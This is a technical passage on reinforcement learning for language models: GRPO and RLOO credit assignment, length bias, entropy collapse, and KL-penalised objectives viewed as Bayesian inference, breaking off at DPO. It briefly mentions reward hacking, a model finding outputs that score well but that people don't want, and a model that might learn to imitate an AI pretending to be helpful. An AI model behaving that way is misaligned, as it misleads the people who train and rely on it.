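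Some researchers deliberately give every token the same credit. RLOO, as *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes it, treats the whole output as one action. In the group of four above, RLOO compares each answer with the average of the other three, so a correct answer gets a weight of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and a wrong one gets −2/3, in the same proportion as GRPO's weights. *Back to Basics* tested this approach on human preferences. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate for every combination of dataset and base model. RLOO in turn beat RAFT, which generates outputs, keeps those with high rewards and finetunes on them. RAFT is much closer to what most people would call filtered supervised finetuning, and it was also less robust to noise in the reward. The bandit description has practical advantages here, but the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm still mattered.

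### Where do the longer answers come from?

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and DeepSeek-AI took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on and check its work. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to how GRPO distributes the reward. In their Countdown runs with the 1.5B model, most of the growth came from wrong answers. Training on right and wrong answers together also lengthened the wrong ones, while training on right answers alone did not.

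GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and then divides by the answer's length. Either feature could be responsible, but the table of four answers suggests it is the division. Answers C and D are equally wrong, but each token in D gets only a quarter of the penalty that each token in C gets. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Among correct answers, it reinforces short ones more strongly, so the effect on length is reversed.

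Liu and colleagues tested this with a modified algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. It still treats prefixes as states and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If either of those caused the problem, Dr. GRPO should have it too.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH questions with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, its answers at first lengthened under both as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, GRPO's answers kept growing, much more than Dr. GRPO's. On the test benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy held up. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards as well as the division by answer length, but this doesn't much weaken the case that the length division caused the difference. All the answers to a question share one standard deviation, so dividing by it gives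 extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, but doesn't favour a long answer over a short one to the same question.

PPO provides further evidence. Its formula does not divide by answer length, and it can give each token a different advantage. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found this division in all five popular open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every training sequence has the same length.

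So the length bias comes mainly from an averaging rule, which can be changed without redefining the state. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains with a GRPO variant called DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. That total is 800 in our example, so each token in C and D gets the same penalty. The correction may affect length more than it improves accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same pattern in performance when it repeated the comparison with Liu and colleagues' variant. Some growth in length also remained after the correction, so the bias doesn't rule out that longer reasoning sometimes helps.

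### Giving credit to parts of an answer

Samineni and colleagues are right that GRPO doesn't work out which tokens earned the reward. PPO's critic is supposed to do this, but on GSM8K PPO did no better than GRPO or filtered finetuning. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Hista and Numca*. They compared different methods' predictions of the value of a partial answer with estimates from 20 fresh continuations of each prefix. The PPO critic's predictions clustered tightly around the average reward for the question, which GRPO already uses as its baseline. If critics usually behave like this, PPO is effectively GRPO with extra computation, and we shouldn't take its results as evidence that prefix values are useless.

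Their two alternatives estimate these values from answers the algorithm has already sampled. Numca is meant for mathematics and uses numbers as milestones. It merges branches of the tree of prefixes by treating partial solutions that contain the same numbers so far as one state, whatever their wording. The value of that state is the average final reward of the answers that passed through it. Hista is more general. It finds the partial answers whose activations inside the model are most similar and averages their final rewards, giving closer ones more weight.

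On a set of general mathematics problems, with values between 0 and 1, the average error was 0.208 for GRPO's group average, 0.187 for the PPO critic and 0.145 for Hista. Sampling two new continuations from each prefix gave an error of 0.160, so Hista did slightly better without extra sampling. Numca was the most accurate on problems with many intermediate numbers but no better than the group average on science questions. Hista's results suggest that the activations group together some partial answers with similar values.

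The effect on training was smaller. Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO for nine base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks. The average score rose by 0.5 to 2.3 points for eight of the models and fell by 0.4 for the other. The average score also fell slightly when they added Hista to GSPO, an algorithm that optimises whole responses. Better credit for parts of an answer helps a little on these problems, but giving every token the same credit evidently does not do much harm.

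*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal difference learning to train a *process reward model*, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. The method adjusts each step's score towards the rewards of the next few steps plus the model's own estimate of the value after them. It needs successive states, so it has no counterpart for a bandit, where nothing follows the single choice. *TDRM* then combines the process reward model's score with the result of an automatic checker and trains with GRPO. With 2,500 training examples, it matched results that the baseline methods reached with 50,100. In the paper's formula, however, GRPO still standardises one combined reward per answer and applies it to all the tokens. The gain may therefore come from a more informative score for the whole answer rather than more precise credit for each part.

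### What does sampling add to maximum likelihood?

All of these methods have the model generate new answers during training, which takes a lot of compute. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked when this is worth doing, mainly for training on human preferences. The alternative, maximum likelihood, takes less compute and adjusts the model directly to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

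The two approaches provably give the same result if optimisation is perfect and the reward model can represent exactly the same preferences as the language model. In this idealised case, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is an indirect way to reach the maximum likelihood solution. Information theory suggests that the extra steps could even be harmful, because a reward model can only lose information about the human judgements it learned from, and sampling from the language model creates no new judgements.

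In practice, sampling still helped. The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts under two conditions. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to pairs of better and worse outputs. The first condition used pairs that people had labelled. In the second, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same human labels ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the condition with sampling had a win rate roughly 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap held as the team varied the amount of preference data.

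Swamy and colleagues explain this by suggesting that it may take fewer examples to learn what makes a good summary than to learn how to write one. If so, the reward model learns a fairly simple standard from the data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the language models that do well by that standard. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model selected summaries about as well as one of the same size.

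If the explanation is right, the benefit should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. To test this, the team first had the models write two-word summaries, and sampling improved the win rate by about one point at most. They then returned to full summaries but scored them by their overlap with a reference summary. Judging this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. Sampling brought no improvement there either. These tests don't prove the explanation, but several rival explanations fared worse. For example, nearly tripling the number of prompts for sampling brought almost no gain, which counts against the idea that extra samples just make optimisation easier.

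Swamy and colleagues describe the two-word task as close to a contextual bandit. A full-length summary is also a bandit if we treat it as one action, yet sampling clearly helped there, so calling a task a bandit doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning is useful for it. That depends partly on how many successive choices the output involves and how hard they are to make compared with judging the result. When an automatic checker runs newly written code against its tests, the result is information that no earlier dataset contained, so the objection that sampling creates nothing new doesn't apply.

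## Why does maximising reward narrow the outputs, and is that a fault?

The expected reward for a prompt is the sum of each output's probability times its reward:

E[r(x, y)] = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

Expected reward is linear in the output probabilities. If training moves probability d from one output to another, the expected reward changes by d times the difference between their rewards, however probable either output already is. So when one output has the highest reward, moving probability to it from any other output always raises the expected reward, which is highest when that output has all the probability.

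The base model in the city example has an expected reward of 0.7. Moving the 0.4 on "Visit Paris" to "Try Quito" adds 0.8, moving the 0.3 on "Visit Rome" adds 0.3, and moving the 0.2 on "Try Oslo" adds 0.2. The best policy therefore gives "Try Quito" a probability of 1, with an expected reward of 2 and an entropy of zero. The result is the same however small Quito's lead is. If Quito were worth 1.01 and Rome and Oslo 1 each, the best policy would still never output Rome or Oslo.

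Pretraining doesn't have this effect because it maximises the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the corpus's answers. If a share p of those answers are "Visit Paris" and the model gives that answer a probability π, raising π by a small amount d improves the objective by about d × p/π. This gain shrinks as π grows. Once the model's probabilities match the corpus, p/π is the same for every answer, and moving probability from one answer to another no longer helps.

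If several outputs tie for the highest reward, expected reward doesn't determine how to divide the probability among them. Suppose the rater also gives Oslo a 2. The model then earns 2 whether it always suggests Oslo, always suggests Quito or mixes the two. The base model made Oslo twice as likely as Quito, but keeping that ratio doesn't increase the expected reward.

Korbak and colleagues stress that the narrowing is separate from the better-known problems of reward hacking, where a model finds outputs that score well but that people don't want, and poor exploration, where training never tries the best outputs. In the city example, the rewards are the rater's real preferences and there are only four answers to try, yet the optimum is still a single answer. The two problems affect which answer the model settles on. A model that never sampled "Try Quito" could settle on Oslo, and a mistaken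 reward could lead it to a bad city.

### How training narrows a model further

Real training runs stop well before the optimum, so a trained model still gives some probability to other outputs. But training also narrows the model's outputs in ways the objective doesn't require.

For example, training can favour whichever of several equally rewarded answers was already most likely. A network computes its probabilities from raw scores called *logits*. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that, if each action has its own separate logit, a policy gradient step changes an action's logit by the step size times the action's probability times its advantage. Suppose the two "Try" answers, Oslo and Quito, earn 1 and the two "Visit" answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.3, so Oslo and Quito both have an advantage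 of 0.7. With a step size of 1, Oslo's logit rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and Quito's by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the ratio between their probabilities grows from 2 to about 2.15.

Sampling noise also narrows the outputs. If an algorithm samples eight answers per question, a correct answer with a probability of 0.05 will be missing from about two thirds of the groups. Whenever it is missing, the other correct answers get credit and its probability falls.

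Clipping can also change the entropy. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the rewards random, so that there was nothing to learn, and proved that, under certain conditions, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower one raises it. With an upper limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 in one round, but a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Part of the narrowing in a given run may therefore come from a setting that developers can change.

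### Rewarding a model for saying "Paris"

An early experiment shows both kinds of narrowing. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, finetuned GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, with 17 rewards. Nine of the rewards were 1 for any text that contained a particular word and 0 for all others. One of the words was "Paris", which appeared in about one text in 2,000 before finetuning.

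With plain REINFORCE, the reward reached its maximum early in training, while the texts became repetitive and moved far from GPT-2's usual output. The model rewarded for mentioning "Paris" repeated the word as often as it could, though one mention earned the full reward. For "Vampire", many outputs were little more than that word repeated.

The objective doesn't require this repetition, since any text that mentions Paris once is already optimal. The repetition probably comes from how the model learns. Suppose a text has 20 places for a word and the model writes "Paris" in each with a probability of 0.1. The chance of at least one mention is 88%, and raising the probability to 0.3 makes it 99.9%. Writing "Paris" more often is a simple way to make the reward almost certain. The model could learn to stop after the first mention, because the word is there in its prefix, but the reward doesn't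 favour stopping. REINFORCE also gives every token in a successful text the same credit, including repeats of "Paris".

Another run used a reward without ties. The team took a classifier that recognises very positive text and gave each text that passed a reward equal to its probability under the original GPT-2. Many texts can pass, but usually only one is the most probable. All 10,000 samples from the trained model were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism. The reward came from a good distribution over positive texts, but training maximised the probability instead of sampling in proportion to it. With the same classifier, two sentences made up about 80% of the samples even from PPO with a KL penalty.

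Khalifa and colleagues point out that if variety doesn't matter, a model can trivially satisfy such a constraint every time by repeating one suitable sentence.

### Falling entropy in reasoning models

Cui and colleagues looked for the same tendency in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics and code with automatic checks and no KL penalty. In every run, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

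The relation between accuracy R and entropy H fitted a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If, for illustration, a were 20 points and b were 70, accuracy would be about 16% at an entropy of 1 nat, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the highest accuracy the model could reach. The team used only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve under three different reinforcement learning algorithms.

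Their explanation is that entropy falls when the actions that are already likely also have high advantages, and rises when unlikely actions have high advantages. The city request starts as the second case, because its best answer is the least likely one. The first updates would make the four probabilities more even, and entropy would fall only later, as most of the probability moved to "Try Quito". In mathematics, a capable model's likely answers are more often the correct ones, so training mostly strengthens what the model already does. When the team measured the relation between likelihood and advantage during a run, it stayed positive throughout and was stronger on easy questions than on hard ones.

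A model with low entropy per token can still produce many different outputs, because the entropies of successive tokens add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 2,000 tokens comes to about 20 nats, as much as an even choice among nearly 500 million texts. Many of these texts might differ only in wording, since entropy does not distinguish differences in wording from differences in meaning.

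The curve also doesn't show that entropy controls accuracy, because both change steadily during training. Cui and colleagues found two methods that keep entropy high without the low accuracy that the curve, taken literally, implies. Both restrict updates on the small fraction of tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. With one of them, KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in ordinary GRPO after GRPO's entropy had levelled off. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion. Two more familiar methods didn't improve accuracy. An entropy bonus either had little effect, made entropy explode or kept it stable without improving results, and a KL penalty kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. The curve therefore describes runs in which nobody intervenes to control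 entropy, and Cui and colleagues doubt that it holds even for all of those, since others have seen different patterns with other models and data.

Later work is more sceptical about entropy as a guide. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that findings conflict and asks whether entropy has any direct causal effect on performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several algorithms on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but the larger model still scored 71.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems, against 77.2% for the best method. Clip-Cov, the other technique from Cui and colleagues, had the highest average accuracy with the smaller model. With the larger model, its score on the MATH problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps late in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose entropy stayed high while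 its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. High entropy seems to help only if the model is also learning which outputs are good.

### Do we want the best output or a range of outputs?

These studies mostly treat low entropy as a problem for learning, because a model that has stopped producing new outputs can't find better ones. This is an ordinary concern in reinforcement learning, and it would disappear if the model had already found the best output. Korbak and colleagues go further, arguing that even if a text is the best one, "we still would not want the LM to generate only" that text.

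Some alignment researchers disagree that this narrowing is a fault. They argue that an optimal action is rarely random, and that we usually want a model to give the output that looks best given what it knows. If we want ten different suggestions, we should reward variety directly rather than keep the model close to the distribution of web text, which nobody chose for that purpose. On this view, keeping a model near its starting point is useful mainly because the model continues to explore and there is time to update the reward model as the outputs change.

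Others want the trained model to remain a *conditional* of the original one, meaning the original distribution restricted to texts that meet some condition. Their reason is that feedback is unreliable. We may never be able to judge accurately whether a model's answers to hard questions are true, and a model that maximises a flawed reward will exploit the flaws.

Suppose the rater's score of 2 for Quito might be wrong. One model always answers "Try Quito". Another is the base model restricted to answers that score at least 1, so it suggests Rome half the time, Oslo a third of the time and Quito a sixth of the time. The table shows the average true value of each model's answers.

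| True value of "Try Quito" | Base model | Restricted base model | Always "Try Quito" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as scored | 0.7 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| −10 | −0.5 | −0.83 | −10 |

If the worst possible value is 0, the restricted model does better on average only when the score is wrong more than half the time. If a mistake has a value of −10, it does better when the chance of a mistake is above one in twelve. So the case for keeping the distribution depends on how bad the errors in the reward might be. Someone who knew the chance of an error could lower Quito's reward instead, but they couldn't do this for the dangerous errors, which nobody has thought of.

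Korbak replied that the difference is largely philosophical. Staying close to the original distribution of human text may be valuable in itself if we want a conversational source of knowledge, but it is at most a means to an end if we want a decision-maker and language is only a way to train it. He also suggested that web text might already be close to what people want. Training would then need to change the model only slightly, and the reward model would have to be accurate only on texts similar to those it was trained on.

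Some of the base model's variety, though, consists of texts that nobody would write, because pretraining penalises a model only lightly for spreading a little probability over them. Narrowing can remove these errors.

### Could a reward ask for variety?

Korbak and colleagues concede that in tasks such as translation and summarisation we may care only about the best output for a given source text. They still give three reasons for keeping a distribution: it shows how uncertain the model is, the single most likely output is often poor, and methods such as majority voting need a range of samples. Their critics can reply that a reward can account for each of these, if necessary by scoring several outputs together.

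This answer is mathematically sound. Suppose the model gives two independent suggestions, and the pair earns the sum of its rewards plus a bonus of 2 if the cities differ. The expected bonus depends on products of probabilities, so the objective is no longer linear in them and the best policy can be a mixture. Here the best policy suggests Quito two thirds of the time, Rome and Oslo a sixth each, and Paris never. It scores 4.33 on average, against 4 for always suggesting Quito. However, the person who sets the bonus determines how much variety there is, and the base model's probabilities don't affect the result.

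Uncertainty is perhaps the easiest of the three to reward, and rewarding it doesn't require several outputs. The model can state its confidence as a number, and the reward can be 1 minus the squared error. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and stating 1 earns only 0.7, so even a model with a single fixed response would do best by reporting its uncertainty honestly. But developers have to plan for this in advance, because an ordinary reward for correct answers does not protect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also less well calibrated.

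The poor quality of the most likely output is a weaker reason, at least when the reward is accurate. In models trained to imitate text, the most probable output need not be the best, but after successful training on reward, it is the one with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues mention minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from translation that in its usual form picks the candidate most similar on average to the model's other samples. This also maximises a score. Computing the score requires a distribution, but that could come from a separate copy of the base model.

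Majority voting takes the most common of several answers. If each sample has an independent 60% chance of being correct and there is only one possible wrong answer, a vote among three samples is correct 64.8% of the time. With many more samples, the vote is almost always correct. But a model that had learned to always give its most common answer would get the same benefit from one sample. Voting helps a model that has not yet concentrated on the right answer, unless it has already concentrated on a wrong one.

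The three reasons show how much a reward can leave out, but they don't show that reward maximisation can't preserve what we want from a distribution. A developer who starts from the base model gets some variety and some useful information about uncertainty without specifying either, while one who relies on reward alone has to notice that both matter and decide how much to reward each.

Those who want a conditional of the base model also have to specify which one, because many different conditionals can fit the same reward. If we reward a model for helpful answers, the result might resemble the base model's prediction of what a very helpful AI would write, what an AI pretending to be helpful would write, or text that happens to be helpful. All of these can earn the same reward in training and still lead to different behaviour on new prompts. Even if the outputs stayed varied, we would not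 know from that which of them the model had learned.

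## How does a penalty for leaving the original model lead to Bayesian inference?

The penalised objective used for InstructGPT and similar models picks out one particular distribution for the trained model to match. For a single prompt, which the formulas here leave out, the objective is

J = E[r(y)] − β KL(π_θ, π₀)

where the average is over the outputs of π_θ. To find the model that maximises it, take the base model, multiply the probability of each output by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The result is the *tilted distribution*:

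π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two distributions:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

We can now substitute this into J and write the KL penalty as an average over the model's outputs:

J = E[β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z − β log(π_θ/π₀)]

J = β log Z − β E[log(π_θ/π*)]

J = β [log Z − KL(π_θ, π*)]

The base model cancels between the first and second lines. Z depends on the base model, the rewards and β, but not on θ, so training can raise J only by reducing the divergence of π_θ from π*. This divergence is zero only when the two are equal, so π* is the best policy for the penalised objective.

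The proof involves two KL divergences. The penalty, KL(π_θ, π₀), measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and KL(π_θ, π*) measures how far it still is from the target. At the optimum, KL(π_θ, π*) is zero, but the penalty is usually positive.

### How much variety does the penalty preserve?

In the city example with β = 1, the four products of probability and exponentiated reward are 0.4, 0.815, 0.544 and 0.739. They add up to Z = 2.498, and dividing each one by Z gives the second row of the table.

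| Model | Paris | Rome | Oslo | Quito | Expected reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.160 | 0.326 | 0.218 | 0.296 | 1.14 | 0.22 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.232 | 0.155 | 0.571 | 1.53 | 0.80 |
| Target, β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 1.91 | 1.87 |
| Always "Try Quito" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

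The target gives some probability to every output that the base model could produce, so the penalty prevents full collapse. At β = 1, the target is slightly more spread out than the base model (an entropy of 1.35 nats compared with 1.28), because the best answer was the least likely one there.

Even with the penalty, the model can still concentrate most of its probability on one output. One extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds relative to another by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 54.6 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, "Try Quito" gets 91.5% of the probability. A small β also magnifies errors in the reward. If a reward model overrates one answer by 0.1 points, that answer's odds rise by about 11% at β = 1 and by 49% at β = 0.25.

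Rome and Oslo have the same reward, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 3 to 2 at every β. With the penalty, the base model determines the relative probabilities of answers with equal reward, and the reward only shifts probability between answers with different rewards.

Korbak and colleagues describe β as setting how much reward justifies a given departure from the base model. If we lower β slightly from 1, the target's expected reward rises by about 1 point for each additional nat of KL. At β = 0.25, a gain of only a quarter of a point justifies a further nat.

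### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, the probability of each possibility before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then divides by the sum of these products to give the *posterior*. The tilted distribution π* has the same form as the posterior, with the base model π₀ as the prior, exp(r/β) in place of the probability of the evidence, and Z as the sum.

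Korbak and colleagues assume in their proof that rewards are never positive, because exp(r/β) can't exceed 1 if it is to be a probability. If rewards have an upper limit, we can meet this condition by subtracting the same constant from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged. In the city example, subtracting 2 makes the rewards −2, −1, −1 and 0.

At β = 1, we can then imagine a rater who accepts "Visit Paris" with probability 0.14, "Visit Rome" or "Try Oslo" with probability 0.37 each, and "Try Quito" always. Suppose the base model keeps making suggestions until the rater accepts one. The accepted answers follow π* exactly, and getting one takes about three suggestions on average. At β = 0.25 the rater is much stricter, and getting an accepted answer takes about nine.

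Sometimes this evidence has a natural meaning. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* at β = 1 is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A reward model fitted to human rankings also has a reasonable interpretation at β = 1, because the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a labeller prefers one output to the other. The base model makes Quito a third as likely as Rome, and a labeller would prefer Quito at odds of 2.72 to 1, so the posterior makes Quito 0.91 times as likely as Rome.

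Other values of β are harder to justify this way. At β = 0.25 the evidence is exp(r) to the fourth power, as if four independent raters had all accepted the answer. If the reward reflects only one rater's judgement, this counts the same evidence four times. Korbak and colleagues note that β can be absorbed into the reward, which simplifies the notation but doesn't establish how strong the evidence is.

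### The objective as a lower bound

The total Z is the probability of the evidence, averaged over the prior. (Shifting the rewards to make them negative only adds a constant to log Z.) Dividing the identity for J by β gives

J/β = log Z − KL(π_θ, π*)

Since the divergence can't be negative, J/β is never larger than log Z. Statisticians call a quantity like this an *evidence lower bound* and use it in *variational inference*, which approximates a posterior that is too hard to compute. They choose a family of distributions that are easy to work with and search it for the one with the highest bound, which also has the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. Here the family is every distribution the network can represent by changing θ.

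With β = 1 in the city example, log Z is 0.92. The base model scores 0.70, and a model that always suggests Quito scores −0.30 because its reward of 2 is smaller than its penalty of 2.30. These scores are 0.22 and 1.22 nats below log Z, and those gaps equal the models' divergences from π*. By this measure, the base model is much closer to π* than the model with the highest possible reward.

Developers can maximise the bound with ordinary policy gradient methods. They replace the reward with

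r′(y) = r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π₀(y))

and J becomes the expected value of r′. This is an unusual reward, because it changes whenever the model does. An output earns less as the model makes it more probable. Differentiating J therefore produces an extra term, −β E[∇log π_θ(y)], but that term is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. PPO can treat r′ as fixed at each update, and the average update is the same as it would be in variational inference.

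### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates *modelling*, which means choosing the target distribution, from *inference*, which means finding a way to produce outputs that follow it, at least approximately.

Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target distribution. A developer who wants a dialogue system to behave normally but never swear can give every text containing a swear word a probability of zero and keep the relative probabilities of the others. This doesn't require a scale of rewards, and the target can't collapse onto a single polite sentence.

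There are also several ways to do the inference. Finetuning stores an approximation to the target in the network's weights. A developer can instead keep the weights fixed and change how the model generates text. The simplest method, rejection sampling, discards unacceptable outputs and tries again, as the imagined rater did. It works well if most outputs are acceptable but takes a lot of computation if almost none are. More complex methods adjust the probabilities during generation. All these methods can have the same target, π*, so we can compare them by how closely they match it and how much computation they need.

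The separation also lets us distinguish two kinds of failure. Suppose the target is π* at β = 1, but the trained model always suggests Quito. The inference has failed, even though the model's expected reward is 2, above the target's 1.14. If the trained model instead matches π*, but users complain that it still suggests Paris 16% of the time, the inference has worked and the developer needs a different target, perhaps with a smaller β or a lower reward for Paris. More training wouldn't help in either case. Someone who looked only at the average reward would think the first model had succeeded and the second needed more training.

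The failures are harder to tell apart in a real language model, because nobody can compute Z by summing over every possible text. A developer can estimate Z by averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the base model, but rare outputs may dominate the average. At β = 0.25, "Try Quito" accounts for 91.5% of Z, and ten samples from the base model would miss it about 35% of the time. Comparing two trained models is easier, because Z is the same for both. The one with the higher J is closer to π*, but this doesn't show how close either one is.

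The formula for the reward gives a more direct way to check whether the model has reached π*. If it has, r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π₀(y)) equals β log Z for every output to the same prompt. A developer can calculate this quantity for a few outputs without knowing Z, and if it varies, the model hasn't reached π*.

### Is the penalty really about inference?

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalised objective succeeds because of the KL divergence, not the reward maximisation. They say that maximising reward without the penalty leads to degenerate models, while some methods that minimise a divergence but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning work well. One such method is generative distributional control, from Khalifa and colleagues, which minimises a forward KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is correct to describe the penalised objective as reinforcement learning,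 but that this only redescribes the objective and gives no reason for choosing r′ as the reward.

The first half of this argument now looks too general. Cui and colleagues trained reasoning models without a KL penalty, and the models became more accurate even as their entropy fell. With PPO, clipping alone may also keep a well-tuned run stable.

The InstructGPT team originally used the penalty because the reward model is imperfect. That reason and the Bayesian argument justify the same term but suggest different choices of β. A developer who wants only to guard against errors in the reward can drop the penalty if they have a perfectly reliable checker, but one who treats the base model as a prior with useful information about good text still has a reason to keep it. The algebra holds in either case, so it can't be used to choose between the two reasons.

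Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is preliminary. It offers little guidance on hyperparameters, including β. It also takes the reward model as given, but in the studies they cite, annotators agreed with one another only 68% to 72% of the time, so it is unclear whose judgement the evidence represents.

They also say that it doesn't explain why, throughout the RLHF training that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, the expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π_θ, π₀). The tilted distribution suggests part of an explanation. If the rewards of the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the expected reward by σ²/β and produces a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ√(2 KL). The city rewards aren't normally distributed, but they come close to the same pattern. When β falls from 1 to 0.25, the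 KL grows by a factor of 8.5, whose square root is 2.9, and the gain in reward by a factor of 2.8.

This calculation relates the targets for different values of β to one another. Bai and colleagues observed a single model at different points in training, and a model need not pass through the tilted distributions on its way to the final one. The calculation explains their result only if training roughly follows that path.

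### A value for every prefix

So far the target has been a distribution over complete outputs, but a language model generates one token at a time. To sample from π* token by token, we need its probability for each next token, which depends on the possible continuations after that token.

Let s be a prefix, and let the base model complete it in every possible way. Define the value of the prefix as

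V(s) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average is over the base model's completions of s. For a complete output, V is just the reward. Adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that begin with s shows that π* gives the prefix a probability of π₀(s) exp(V(s)/β)/Z. Dividing this probability for the longer prefix by the one for the shorter prefix gives the probability of the next token a:

π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp((V_next − V_now)/β)

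Here V_now is the value of s and V_next is the value after adding a to s. Compared with the base model, the target makes tokens that raise the value more likely and tokens that lower it less likely.

In earlier sections, "value" meant the expected reward when the current model continues the text. V always uses the base model's completions instead, and it gives extra weight to those with high reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call it a *soft value*. The table compares the two values for the city request, taking the base model as the current model.

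| Prefix | Expected reward under base model | V at β = 1 | V at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.700 | 0.916 | 1.447 |
| "Visit" | 0.429 | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| "Try" | 1.333 | 1.453 | 1.734 |

As β grows, V approaches the expected reward. As β shrinks, V approaches the reward of the best completion, because a model with a weak penalty can steer towards that completion later.

At β = 1, starting with "Try" raises the value from 0.916 to 1.453, so the probability of "Try" rises from 0.30 to 0.30 × exp(0.537) = 0.513. After "Try", the probability of "Quito" rises from 0.333 to 0.333 × exp(2 − 1.453) = 0.576. Multiplying 0.513 by 0.576 gives 0.296, the probability of "Try Quito" in the target.

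A method that ignores later rewards would wrongly leave "Try" at 0.30 and adjust only the second word, because neither first word earns a reward by itself. "Try Quito" would then have a probability of 0.173 instead of 0.296, and the expected reward would be 0.94 instead of 1.14. Methods that adjust a model's next-token probabilities during generation without estimating V can make this error.

The values also obey a *soft Bellman equation*:

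V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(V(s, a)/β)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens. Clavier and colleagues prove that solving an equivalent equation gives the optimal policy for the penalised objective. In the city example, the values for "Visit" and "Try" are enough to calculate the value of the prompt, which is the starting state. This value equals β log Z, where Z is also the total in Bayes' rule.

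The posterior thus contains a value for every prefix, even though its definition mentions only complete texts. Korbak and colleagues can define the target without mentioning states, but any method that generates text from it token by token must account for these values, at least implicitly. The prefixes still form a tree, so the formula doesn't make learning about one prefix any more useful for another. The formula also relies on transitions being deterministic, as they are in text. Random transitions would change how the posterior relates to the best policy.

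### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the reward also makes it possible to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual assumption, the *Bradley–Terry model*, that the probability of a person preferring output y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

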